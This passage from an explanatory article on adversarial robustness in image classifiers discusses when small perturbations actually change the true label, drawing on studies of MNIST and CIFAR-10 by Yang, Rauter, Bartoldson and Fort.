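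One classifier uses the mark and the other uses the brightness. The attack may change each number by up to 0.6. Every image is only 0.5 from the other class, so the attack can move every mark across zero.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, original labels | Accuracy after the marks cross zero, people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the mark | 0% | 100% |
| Reads the brightness | 99% | 1% |

The test ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order. With a budget of 0.4, no image's true label changes, and the classifiers score 100% and 99%. But that budget is too small to include a brightness change of 1.1, which keeps the true label the same but reverses the second classifier's answer.

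### Is the trade-off inevitable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images with different labels and found 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. They also prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier labels them all correctly and keeps the same label under any change of up to r. Here r is about 0.37 for MNIST and 0.106 (27/255) for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, and that current training methods cause the conflict when it occurs.

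Both papers can be right, because Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in the datasets, and people can read many digits that MNIST doesn't contain. Their guarantee covers a budget of 0.3, yet people saw a new digit in 14 to 21 of the 100 images altered by that much. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy on the originals would give all 100 altered images their old labels.

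Better training can reduce the trade-off. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) had ten people relabel 500 digits made with the program from the 2020 study. They then trained on these digits and tested on the hand-made ones.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
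|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of image together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

At one point in the combined training, the network was nearly as robust as the second network and much closer to human judgement, with figures of 87% and 76%. But the training was unstable, and Rauter and colleagues chose that point afterwards.

The ordinary network needed human labels during retraining to stay accurate on normal digits. When the group instead retrained it with labels assigned by the program, its accuracy on those digits fell to 7.9%, compared with 95% with human labels.

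### People on the standard CIFAR-10 test

The MNIST budgets are unusually large. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, so label changes ought to be rarer there. Brian Bartoldson and three colleagues checked this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their classifier set a 2024 record of 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong.

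On average, the three people gave about 64% of these images their original label, 25% lower than their score on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson's group estimates human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that the three would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly.

That assumption is generous, since nobody looked at those 7,371 images. But the attack didn't cause all of the remaining 9.5%. The three people also misread somewhat more than one in ten of the unaltered versions, so perhaps a third of their errors came from small, unclear photographs.

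The group counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the judges gave the same label as the classifier, because a horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

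Leaving out the 727 images raises the classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the score, because the group removed images that the classifier got wrong and checked none that it got right. An image that now looks like a dog, but which the classifier still calls a horse, would still count as correct. A more cautious correction would keep every image and accept the classifier's answer on the 280 or so where most people agreed with it, which gives about 76.6%.

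Bartoldson's group also extrapolated from more than 200 training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power goes into training. They see the match with estimated human accuracy as a sign that invalid images cause this limit, but the match may be partly luck because the human estimate is rough. Yang and colleagues' result also implies that a classifier could score above 90% by keeping the original label even on images that people now see differently.

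*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two similar images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. After changes of at most 8/255 to the images, most of a lecture audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. This evidence is anecdotal, since it covers only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers.

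Fort mainly discusses a programming error that let an earlier attack exceed its perturbation limit. The attack, whose senior author was Tramèr, ran for up to 20 rounds and started each one from the previous round's image instead of the original. Changes meant to stay within 8/255 therefore reached as much as 160/255 and covered the images in heavy noise.

Even so, most failures on the standard test are real. By the rule Bartoldson's group used, 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still valid. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* gives a broader reason to attribute failures to the networks rather than the images. Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent ways, whereas the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. Many of the images the network accepts look like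 noise to people. Even the most robust networks in the study accepted far too wide a range of images, and they showed any resemblance to human perception in only a few classes.

### How far the bound protects the label

The table roughly compares the budgets using the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. The third column gives ε as a percentage of half the smallest distance between classes. Above 100%, the norm balls around the closest two images from different classes overlap.

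| Collection | ε | Relative to half the distance between classes | Labels changed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 109% | 37% by program, 88% by hand |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 81% | 21% by program, 26% by hand |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 30% | 7% of the test set |

Label changes become less common as the relative budget shrinks, but they still occur at 30%. The last row may understate how common they are, because AutoAttack is designed only to fool a classifier, while Tramèr and colleagues aimed to change what people see.

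Generated images lose their labels much more often than norm-bounded ones. In the CIFAR-10 study, 28% of the apparent failures were invalid, whereas in the large-step tests by Maryam and colleagues, people did not confirm about two-thirds of them. The CIFAR-10 study had a more lenient rule for validity, under which one confident person's judgment could be enough. But its classifier was also exceptionally robust, so because of the selection effect, an ordinary network would probably have a lower share of false failures.
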